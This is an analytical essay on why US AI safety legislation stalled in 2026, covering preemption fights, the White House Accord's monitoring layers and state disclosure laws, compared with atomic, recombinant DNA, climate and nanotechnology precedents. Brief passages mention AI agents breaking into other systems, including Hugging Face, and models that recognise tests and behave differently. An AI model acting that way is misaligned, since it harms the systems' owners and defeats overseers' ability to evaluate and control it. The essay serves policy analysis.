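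The dispute over state laws was specific to AI and did more damage. The industry and many Republicans want one national standard. Many Democrats will give up state laws only for a federal law at least as strong. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so an AI bill needs both groups, but a clause overriding state laws to attract Republicans puts off many Democrats. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding the states with a weak federal standard, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The main House bill, from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which made it unpopular with some Democrats and safety advocates.

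The best evidence that the dispute mattered is what happened to that bill after the election. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan reworked it to override only less strict state laws, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. She may go ahead without him. But the new version also adds audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors, so the clause on state laws may not be his only objection.

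Trump's opposition works partly through the veto and partly through Republican leaders, who decide what gets a vote and gain little by scheduling a bill against a danger the president has called a hoax. His influence is hard to separate from those leaders' own views in Washington, but easier to see in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, proposed a bill requiring developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Defying the White House didn't end Fiefia's career. He went on to beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with nearly 70 percent of the vote.

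Trump's remarks in September did not end the Senate talks either. The day after he used the word "hoax", Thune said he was still working with Klobuchar on what he considered the "right approach", and Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, rejected Trump's description outright.

Fear of losing to China makes doing nothing look like the cautious choice, because any burden a rule puts on American developers seems to help a rival get ahead. In September, Johnson used this argument against a moratorium. But neither the Senate draft nor Obernolte and Trahan's bill proposed a moratorium, and the argument is much weaker against a requirement to test a model or report an incident.

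The same fear can also help produce rules. In November both Johnson and the House Democrats' leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported using the annual defence bill to restrict chip exports. Those restrictions would cost Nvidia sales. Because of rivalry with China, Congress seems to favour rules that hurt Chinese developers more than American ones.

Disputes over committee jurisdiction have had less effect so far. AI affects trade, defence, energy, banking and the courts, so many committees can claim a bill, and each chair gains influence by keeping control of the subject. In November Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a select committee to bring the work together. Cruz said that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense", and Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Finance Committee, wanted details first. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming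 committee leaders were lobbying against a similar panel in the House. However, the main Senate bill in September stalled even though it was being negotiated around one committee. Jurisdiction is more likely to cause delay in 2027, when Democrats will have to choose among several chairs' bills.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the day the news of the standstill appeared, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. A committee of independent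 board members should receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

The first layer directly addresses the incidents of that summer. The third is weaker than it sounds, because the accord doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The accord also has no penalties, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out.

A White House task force took charge of AI policy that autumn and adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). On 3 December it met the companies and set deadlines. The companies are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They made a softer promise about board review, saying they "will aim" to have had a board committee review their compliance by the January date, according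 to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Voluntary pledges can relieve the pressure for a law, because legislators who would rather not vote can cite the pledges instead. Johnson had said two weeks before the signing that the companies could "self-police". But the accord can't have caused September's failure, since the House had left and the Senate talks had stalled before it was signed. Democrats kept pressing for legislation afterwards. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called Trump unserious about the risks and by mid-October had introduced a new AI risk bill with Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). If the accord eased the pressure on anyone, it was probably Republicans, but they held no vote that would show it.

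A pledge can also make a later law easier to pass. Once a company is paying for an auditor, it loses little if a law makes its rivals pay for one too. The signatories conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. California's law on safety frameworks likewise followed the promises companies made at Seoul.

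### Why states got there first

| Bill | Main duties for developers of the largest models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Take reasonable care against catastrophe or risk being sued by the state | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety protocol and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 |
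| Utah, HB 286 | Publish safety and child-protection plans and report incidents within 15 days | Died in the state Senate in 2026 |

California and New York mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing about the risks. Neither state decides in advance whether a model is safe enough to release. Both governors signed narrower legislation than their legislatures had first passed, and without that narrowing neither state would probably have got a law.

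A state bill faces fewer obstacles than a federal one. In California and New York, Democrats control both chambers and the governor's office, and a bill needs only a simple majority. States also get more attempts, since there are 50 legislatures and only one Congress. If each legislature had a 4 percent chance of passing such a law in a given year, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one would pass it would be 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87 percent. This figure is only an illustration, because real legislatures copy one another and face the same lobbyists. California's attempt matters more than most, because many of the leading developers are based there and none of them can easily give up the California market.

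Opponents of state AI laws tried twice in 2025 to have Congress block them. In the summer, Republicans put a moratorium on such laws into a large tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, gave up on adding a similar measure to the defence bill, although Trump had endorsed the effort. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to a coalition of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders. Its members could block a bill without agreeing on what the rules should be. Passing a federal standard would be harder because they would have to agree on one.

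Transformer concluded that overriding state laws without a serious federal substitute was "dead in the water". Events in 2026 supported this, as both the Senate draft and Obernolte and Trahan's bill paired the override with duties for developers. But the states' freedom to regulate AI still depends partly on the White House. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the letter to Utah followed two months later.

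### Whether the alarm faded

The years after ChatGPT fit Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle quite well. Alarm rose in 2023, the fight over SB 1047 made the drawbacks of regulation clear in 2024, and by the Paris summit of February 2025 governments had moved on to other concerns. The British and American AI safety institutes survived after the alarm faded, as Downs would have expected, but Biden's executive order did not.

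Three months after Coxon's resignation, legislators' interest had not faded in the same way. In November more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protection from data centres' electricity costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that Sanders used that phrase on the Senate floor on 2 December and planned to reintroduce his ban on superintelligence in January. He has to reintroduce it because any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January expires. A bill introduced in October is therefore better evidence of what its sponsor wants to be known for than of an attempt to pass it.

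In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) counted 42 members of the next Senate and 120 members of the next House who had said something by November that took catastrophic risk from AI seriously. That January, an analyst had found only about 20 such members in both houses combined. The increase is probably real, but its size is unknown because the two counts used different criteria. Amram also used an AI model for the first pass of grading and checked the grades more carefully for senators than for representatives.

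Evidence about the public is thinner. American searches for "super intelligence" roughly tripled at one point after Trump's renaming order and then settled down, according to TechRadar's *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA*. Searches did not rise worldwide, so the spike probably reflects curiosity about the new name more than fear of the technology. In an exit poll on 3 November, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This seems to conflict with the surveys that ranked AI far below living costs, but a voter can name several major factors, and many may have been thinking of data centres. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres.

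Congress's attention had also begun to shift, as Hilgartner and Bosk would have predicted. In November a national-security scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, turned much of it to AI chips reaching China. Downs's third stage, in which people learn what they would have to give up for a solution, has hardly been tested. Congress has not come close enough to legislating a slowdown for most voters to feel threatened by one.

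### The arithmetic of 2027

Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They will need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so if everybody votes, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. It would be easier to attach AI rules to a bill that Trump wants to sign, such as the next defence bill. Cruz hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, but according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026), Cantwell will probably take over his committee. She objected to his approach in September.

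Unlike laws, investigations need neither Republican votes nor the president's signature. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists dozens of promises by lawmakers to pursue technology companies and the officials who deal with them. Hearings also let a party avoid choosing among its members' bills. Mesa (2026) reports in *Democrats' AI Dilemma* that in September an AI program built by a Jeffries staffer produced a memo recommending "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill". Jeffries's office says he never used it.

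Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, suggested to AP that Democrats align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March 2026. In it, the White House asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. A bill along those lines would have the best chance of Trump's signature, but none of the framework's five aims concerns losing control of AI.

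## How atomic weapons, recombinant DNA, climate change and nanotechnology gained attention

Scientists warned governments about other technologies long before anyone testified about AGI, and AI researchers have sometimes deliberately copied them. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had worked out rules for genetic engineering in 1975. Asilomar is a natural precedent for people who hope that researchers can restrain themselves, and nanotechnology is one for people who expect the alarm about AI to pass. The histories of both, and of atomic weapons and climate change, are more complicated than the lessons people draw from them.

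### Atomic weapons

In June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago wrote a secret report on the political effects of the bomb. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany, chaired the group, and Leo Szilard was a member. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could neither keep the basic physics secret nor monopolize the world's uranium. The group thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima, helped by spying that the group had not taken into account.

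The Franck Report opposed dropping the bomb on Japan without warning, and tried to persuade both those who expected countries to agree to control atomic weapons and those who didn't. If countries could agree, a surprise attack would destroy the trust they needed, so it would be better to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. If they couldn't, the first explosion would start an arms race, so the United States should delay it and extend its lead. The second argument also counted against a demonstration, because that would have started the race too.

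Ten days later the committee advising President Truman confirmed its view that there was no alternative to using the bomb. Franck's group had expertise and a good forecast, but secrecy kept them from telling anyone outside the project. Their report came out only in early 1946, after officials had inked over parts of it.

Hiroshima changed the scientists' public standing more than any argument had. The public now knew them as the people who had made the bomb, and legislators who knew no physics needed somebody to explain it. The scientists soon fought the May-Johnson bill, which Truman asked Congress to pass in October 1945. It would have set up an atomic energy commission that military officers could run, with heavy penalties for sharing information. The House committee allowed one day of hearings. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Szilard and others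 went to Washington, met members of Congress and got a second day. The new Federation of Atomic Scientists had a small office with one secretary, but the League of Women Voters, a large trade union federation and the Farm Bureau supported it. At its height it had about 3,000 members, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*.

Scientists were divided over the bill. Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill* recounts that Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence considered it acceptable. But one of Truman's aides also found fault with it, and Truman dropped it before the end of November. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement on 20 December, according to the American Physical Society. Truman signed a version of it on 1 August 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, putting five civilian commissioners in charge of atomic energy.

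The scientists won civilian control but got little of the openness they wanted. The museum credits them with relaxing the restrictions on sharing knowledge, which is true mainly in comparison with the May-Johnson bill. After a spying case in February 1946, Congress tightened the secrecy provisions. The final act barred the transfer of nuclear technology to other countries and required FBI investigations of anyone who wanted access to the commission's nuclear information, according to Wikipedia's *United States Atomic Energy Commission*. International control, which Franck's group had considered most important, failed at the United Nations.

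Einstein lent his name to a $1 million fund-raising drive in late 1946, in the belief that citizens who knew the facts about atomic weapons would act on them. Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) calls this belief naive. The campaign's main points were sound enough: nobody could monopolise the bomb, there was no defence against it, and an arms race would probably destroy civilisation. But *A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965), a history of the movement, covers only 1945 to 1947, which suggests that the movement was short-lived.

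### The nuclear freeze and *The Day After*

Fear of nuclear war revived several times, most strongly in the early 1980s. Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop making nuclear weapons. President Reagan's military build-up, and his officials' claims that people could survive a nuclear war, drew public attention to the idea. By 1982 up to eight in ten Americans supported a freeze, though about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one. That June more than half a million people marched in New York. The House passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate did not.

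On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City. Freeze groups had obtained advance copies, organised viewing parties and trained members to talk to reporters. Conservatives expected hysteria, but according to Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'*, neither side got what it expected. Hotlines for distressed viewers stayed mostly quiet, and a George Washington University poll found the same level of support for a freeze as before. *Time* reported a poll in which support for Reagan's nuclear policies had risen. Support for a freeze may have stayed level partly because most of the public already backed one.

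Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, asked other questions and found larger effects. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient. People thought they were less likely to survive one and felt less able to help prevent it, yet they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities. Many of these changes also appeared among people who hadn't seen the film, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute to the publicity. But the Soviet Union also walked out of missile talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, and a before-and-after survey can't separate the two effects. The survey also didn't measure whether people acted on their intentions.

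The film may have mattered more through one viewer, Reagan, who wrote in his memoirs that it left him "greatly depressed". David Craig, a former television producer, has written a book crediting the film with helping to end the Cold War, and discusses it in WGBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023). Reagan signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a class of missiles, but that was four years after the broadcast and with a new Soviet leader. Overpeck finds no noticeable immediate effect on foreign policy. Reagan concluded from the film that research on missile defence should go faster, and he continued to deploy missiles in Europe. On the night of the broadcast, his secretary of state went on television to present the film as a case for deterrence. Birkland's point that each side attaches its own meaning to a disaster seems to apply to fictional disasters too.

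Trippenbach and colleagues accept that the film affected opinion and policy, but there is better evidence that it made people think about nuclear war than that it changed what they wanted governments to do.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists warned about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, before it had hurt anyone and while few laboratories could make it. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack called to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a much easier way to combine DNA. Biologists at a conference that June agreed to write to the National Academy of Sciences about the danger, but they were much more divided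 over whether to publish the letter.

The Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would add DNA from animal viruses. They acknowledged that the risk was potential, not demonstrated. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied.

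Berg's letter was precise, and the people who signed it were giving up their own experiments. In contrast, fewer people with power over AI signed the AI letters of 2023 as the demands became more precise. Berg's signers expected to lose some months of work, but they did not expect to lose a market.

About 150 people, including journalists and lawyers, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how to end the pause. The lawyers warned the scientists that they might be sued. The participants agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, and to develop weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that research could continue with less danger. Agreement was easier because the organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the programme, but this was a large omission.

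The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and banned some experiments. A university that broke them could lose its grants, but a private company with no federal money did not have to follow them.

On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plans for a higher-containment laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had long feuded with the university, and some of Harvard's own biologists opposed the plans. After a second hearing in July, the council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier work, which it later extended, and appointed a board of residents, including a nurse and a structural engineer, to study the question. The board heard both sides and concluded that the research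 could go ahead with some extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council made the NIH guidelines, with additions, binding on every laboratory in the city, including private ones. Like New York's council half a century later, it questioned the experts in public, but it could also use its authority over buildings and public health against a laboratory in its own city.

Congress considered more than a dozen bills in 1977 to extend the rules to industry, but none became law. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission to regulate the field. That summer, specialists in infectious disease reported that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and Cohen argued that similar exchanges of DNA happen in nature. Kennedy withdrew his support for his bill in the autumn. From 1978 the NIH repeatedly relaxed its guidelines.

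The usual account is that fears about recombinant DNA eased because the evidence improved. The historian Susan Wright disputed this in a 1986 article, arguing that biologists had narrowed the question to whether one weakened strain could cause an epidemic, and had lobbied Congress hard with answers that had little bearing on other organisms. Both accounts may be right. Later experiments supported the view that the common procedures were safe, but most came after the bills had failed, so legislators gave up more because of expert opinion than because of data.

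### Climate change

President Johnson's science advisers warned him in 1965 that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could change the climate, but the subject didn't become a lasting political issue until 1988, after some false starts. In 1981 it made the front page of the *New York Times* for the first time. In 1983 the Environmental Protection Agency warned of catastrophe, and days later the National Academy of Sciences issued a calmer report. The disagreement interested journalists, but coverage was falling again by 1984, as the historian Spencer Weart recounts in AIP's *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026). In 1981, 38 percent of Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect, and the public was about as familiar with it in 1987.

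James Hansen, who ran a NASA climate institute in New York, testified to the Senate in 1986, 1987 and 1988. The first two testimonies attracted almost no attention. The *Washington Post* ran one article on the first and nothing on the second, and the *New York Times* covered neither. His testimony of 23 June 1988 was front-page news. *Accommodating Climate Change Science* (Besel 2013) compares the three to find out why the last one drew so much more attention.

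When Hansen testified in 1986, he began with how his climate models worked, and a senator had to interrupt to ask what the colours on a map meant. In 1988 he opened with his conclusions that the Earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began, that the greenhouse effect was very probably the cause, and that it was already making heatwaves more likely. He left most of his caveats to the written version. Senator Timothy Wirth, who chaired the 1988 hearing, had agreed to hold it in summer, and had Hansen speak first in case the television crews left early. The temperature in Washington reached a record high that day, during a severe drought.

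Besel compares three occasions when Hansen said much the same thing, so differences between speakers can't explain the result. But nearly everything else changed at once. The 1986 hearing was also in June, so a summer date wasn't enough to draw attention. Other climate scientists used the heat of 1988 to make their case to Congress and got much less coverage, which suggests the weather wasn't enough either. Hansen's wording probably mattered, and so did the newly discovered hole in the ozone layer, which had shown people that industry could damage the atmosphere.

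Hansen did not blame the drought on global warming, and the Associated Press said so in the first sentence of its original report, reprinted as *AP Was There* (2018). Other reporters were less clear about this, and some scientists rebuked Hansen for going beyond the evidence. His colleague Stephen Schneider worried that exaggerated coverage would discredit climate science as soon as the weather turned cold.

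A week after the hearing, many reporters attended a scientific conference in Toronto, which called on governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent by 2005. Later that year two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to review the evidence. Members of Congress introduced about 32 climate bills. The chairman of the Senate energy committee promised to start legislating in 1989 and to "act as fast as the public’s willing to support us", according to the Los Angeles Times (1988).

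Public concern about global warming was broad but not very deep. In a Gallup poll of May 1989, 63 percent of Americans worried about it a great deal or a fair amount. But according to Dunwoody's *Setting The Agenda On Global Warming*, an account of a study by the communication researcher Craig Trumbo, only 12 percent considered it the most important environmental problem even at the peak, in November 1989. Familiarity with the greenhouse effect had meanwhile more than doubled, to 86 percent. Dunwoody concludes that coverage may make people aware of an issue without making them think it important, and that coverage may affect politicians more than the public. The polls on AI show a similar gap between concern and priority.

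Counts of news stories agree on the rise and differ on the fall:

| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Five major US newspapers, stories per paper | About 2 a year until 1987, about 20 in 1988 |
| US newspaper stories in another count | 73 in 1987, 574 in 1990 |
| Trumbo's measures of coverage and concern | Peak in 1989 and 1990, then a steady fall to the end of 1992 |
| Four US newspapers and three television networks, 1988 to 2004 | Highest in 1990, 1992, 1997, 2001 to 2002, and 2004 |

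*Climate change and journalistic norms* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2007), the source of the last row, found that coverage jumped in 1992, the year of the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, whereas Trumbo found a decline. They may differ because they covered different outlets, with Trumbo's including news magazines and science journals. Allan Mazur, who studied global environmental hazards as a group, found, like Trumbo, that coverage fell after 1990, and that it did not recover much between 1992 and 1996.

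Boykoff and Boykoff argue that Downs's cycle can't explain these figures. Downs allowed for occasional revivals after interest fades, but 1988, the year of alarmed discovery, isn't among their five busiest periods. Most of the later peaks followed political events, such as the Kyoto summit of 1997. Coverage was also limited, since the three television networks together broadcast only 293 evening news segments on climate change over 17 years, or about one every three weeks. Downs was right that interest would fall, and right about what stopped it rising further, since cutting emissions meant changing how almost everybody got around and kept warm. But interest remained much higher than it had been before 1988.

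Congress passed a law in 1990 that organised climate research, and in 1992 the United States joined a UN treaty that set no binding limits on emissions. In 1997, shortly before negotiators agreed on binding limits at Kyoto, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The oil industry helped pay for a $13 million advertising campaign against the agreement.

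Ozone depletion led to a stronger treaty than climate change did, although newspapers and television ran far fewer stories about it, even at the peak of interest in ozone. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and by 1987 governments had agreed in Montreal to cut production of the chemicals responsible. A few companies made those chemicals, and they could develop substitutes.

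Attention to climate change has continued to rise and fall. Coverage in seven regions of the world fell by 14 percent in 2025, according to CU Boulder (2026), whose researchers blame shrinking newsrooms and competition from other stories. AIP reports a fall of 38 percent from 2021 to 2025. But a drop in news coverage is weak evidence that people have stopped caring. The share of Americans who were "alarmed" about global warming rose from 11 percent in 2015 to 25 percent in 2025. Weart also cites a 2023 study which found that the Covid-19 pandemic reduced attention to climate change but not worry about it.

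### Nanotechnology

The engineer Eric Drexler set out the promise and the danger of nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined "assemblers", machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If they escaped and could live on ordinary matter, they might consume the biosphere, a possibility that became known as "grey goo". Drexler was an enthusiast who wanted people to prepare for the technology. Al Gore invited him to testify in the Senate in 1992, but still few people took an interest in the danger.

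Bill Joy brought concern about nanotechnology to a much larger audience in April 2000 with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* magazine. Joy had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, so it was hard to dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He warned that robots, engineered organisms and nanoscale machines could copy themselves, and he wanted people to give up research that was too dangerous. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of tiny machines that kills people, followed in 2002. A Canadian campaign group called for a moratorium, and Prince Charles asked Britain's Royal Society to look into the risks.

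These warnings came as the American government was increasing its spending on nanotechnology, a word that officials applied to almost any work on very small structures. Research on coatings and catalysts therefore had the same name as a technology that people feared could end the world. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that Drexler's assemblers were impossible. He said their "fingers" would be too fat to handle single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that living cells already build complicated things from molecules. In their last exchange, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, Smalley accused Drexler and his followers of having "scared our children".

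Smalley was defending a research budget as well as a view of chemistry. Although he never proved that every kind of assembler was impossible, Drexler never showed that anybody could build one. Most chemists sided with Smalley, so politicians had no eminent scientists to quote in support of Drexler.

In April 2003 the House Science Committee held a hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology. Its witnesses included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who opposed giving up research, and Christine Peterson, who had co-founded an institute with Drexler. That December President George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for research over four years. The law restricted nothing, but in it Congress asked for studies of the risks, including self-replicating machines, and told officials to consider whether nanotechnology might help to create "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".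 Few people noticed this reference to superintelligence, which became law 23 years before Trump's renaming order.

By 2004 the fear of grey goo was fading. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering thought regulators should worry instead about people inhaling tiny particles. Drexler himself co-wrote a paper that year explaining that molecular manufacturing would not need free-living replicators. Later rules dealt with particles. Berkeley, California, required companies to report on them from 2006, and the European Union made cosmetics companies label them.

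### The precedents beside AGI

| Case | Who raised the alarm | What spread it | What rule followed | How long attention lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons, 1945 | Scientists who had worked on the bomb | Hiroshima, then hearings in Congress | Civilian control by law, but no international control | About two years, with later revivals |
| Nuclear freeze | Arms-control campaigners, doctors and churches | Reagan's policies, marches and a film | A non-binding House resolution; the film's part in the 1987 treaty is disputed | About four years |
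| Recombinant DNA | The biologists doing the research | A letter, Asilomar and the Cambridge hearings | NIH guidelines and local laws, but no act of Congress | About five years |
| Climate change | Climate scientists | A hot summer, a Senate hearing and Toronto | A research law and a treaty without binding limits | About two years at first, then repeated peaks |
| Nanotechnology | An engineer and a computer executive | A book, an essay and a novel | A research law, and later rules on particles | About four years |
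| AGI | AI researchers and company heads | ChatGPT, open letters, a break-in and a resignation | State disclosure laws and voluntary pledges | Two surges so far, in 2023 and since September 2026 |

The atomic scientists are the most flattering comparison for people who warn about AI, but in some ways the least apt. Nobody in Congress in October 1945 doubted that atomic bombs worked, whereas people still dispute whether AI could permanently escape human control. The government also owned the whole atomic industry, so Congress had to pass a law deciding who would run it after the war. If Congress passes nothing on AI, private companies will carry on developing it. The secrecy rules of 1946 also show how such warnings can backfire, because the scientists persuaded politicians that the bomb was uniquely dangerous, and some politicians concluded that scientists needed watching.

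Recombinant DNA is the best example of researchers pausing their own work, but it is a poor guide to whether AI companies could do the same. In 1974 the researchers mostly knew one another, worked at universities and depended on the same few funders. They had almost no commercial competitors, because the biotechnology industry hardly existed. An AI company that pauses alone may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival within months. Biologists could also test some of their fears by checking whether weakened bacteria survived in the gut. AI developers run tests too, but a model, unlike a bacterium, may recognise a test and behave differently.

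Anyone can look up last year's global temperature. Hansen's climate forecast became more convincing as the years passed, and the IPCC had new measurements for each report. No comparable series of measurements exists for loss of control of AI. Incident counts come closest, but they depend on what companies notice and disclose, and a long run of small incidents would not show how likely a catastrophe was. In one respect, AI should be easier to regulate than fossil fuels, because only a few companies train the most advanced models, while almost everyone burns fossil fuels.

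Nanotechnology looked like a good comparison to people who considered AGI a fantasy. In both cases, a few writers described a machine that would improve or copy itself, and eminent scientists said it was far off or impossible. Nobody built Drexler's assemblers, so the argument remained theoretical and people lost interest. But companies did build AI systems that could write software, find security flaws and work for days without help, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did real damage. Alarm about AI is therefore unlikely to fade for the same reason, although the arrival of these systems doesn't show that the predictions of extinction are right.

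### Choosing cases by how they ended

These cases are a biased sample because they are all famous. Historians write about warnings that reached presidents or produced conferences. Warnings that nobody heeded and that came to nothing have mostly left no record, so it is hard to know what the successful ones did differently.

Studying only the warnings that succeeded can make prominent support look more important than it was. Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings over several decades, and prominent scientists back 80 of them. Ten warnings lead to lasting rules, eight of the 80 with prominent backers and two of the 20 without. One warning in ten succeeds in either group, so the backing makes no difference. But someone who studied only the ten successes would see that eight had prominent backers and might conclude that such support was very important.

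People arguing about AI often choose the one precedent that ended the way they want. A company that prefers self-regulation can cite Asilomar without mentioning the city council or the threat of legislation, and a sceptic can cite nanotechnology without mentioning the ozone layer. Even taken together, the cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because they influenced one another. Joy compared his position with that of the atomic scientists. Weart thinks the fear of nuclear war prepared people to believe that humanity could wreck the climate, and activists moved back and forth between the two causes as each rose and fell. A fairer test would be to list every serious warning that scientists published in, say, 1975 and follow what happened to each, including the forgotten ones.

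### What went with lasting rules

In these cases, the size of the audience seems to have mattered little. *The Day After* reached about 100 million people, but historians can't confidently trace any rule to it. Asilomar had about 150 participants, and American universities still follow guidelines descended from the ones it produced. Accurate forecasts didn't guarantee a rule either. Hansen's main forecast of warming was right, but the United States still rejected Kyoto's binding limits.

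Most of the rules that lasted came from institutions that already had power over the activity. The federal government owned the atomic laboratories, the NIH funded the biologists, and Cambridge could regulate research within the city. The Montreal Protocol on ozone is an exception, because governments had to create a new international system. They could do so partly because the cost was bearable. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, much as biologists could switch to weaker bacteria. Oil and coal had no equally cheap replacement in 1988.

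Advocates also needed a written proposal. McMahon had a bill ready within weeks of Truman's change of mind, and the NIH could start from what the Asilomar participants had agreed. Hansen's testimony prompted dozens of bills, but their sponsors had not settled what they wanted. Narrower demands were easier to draft and accept, but they sometimes left out the larger danger. The atomic scientists got a civilian commission but not international control, and the biologists at Asilomar made laboratories safer without discussing biological weapons.

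No public body has as much power over AI companies as the NIH had over biologists, because private investors fund most AI work. California comes closest, but developers can comply cheaply with its law on safety frameworks. A limit on how capable models may become would cost them far more. In that respect it resembles the emissions limits that senators rejected before Kyoto. Biologists could continue their research safely by using weakened bacteria, but nobody has yet found an equivalent for AI.
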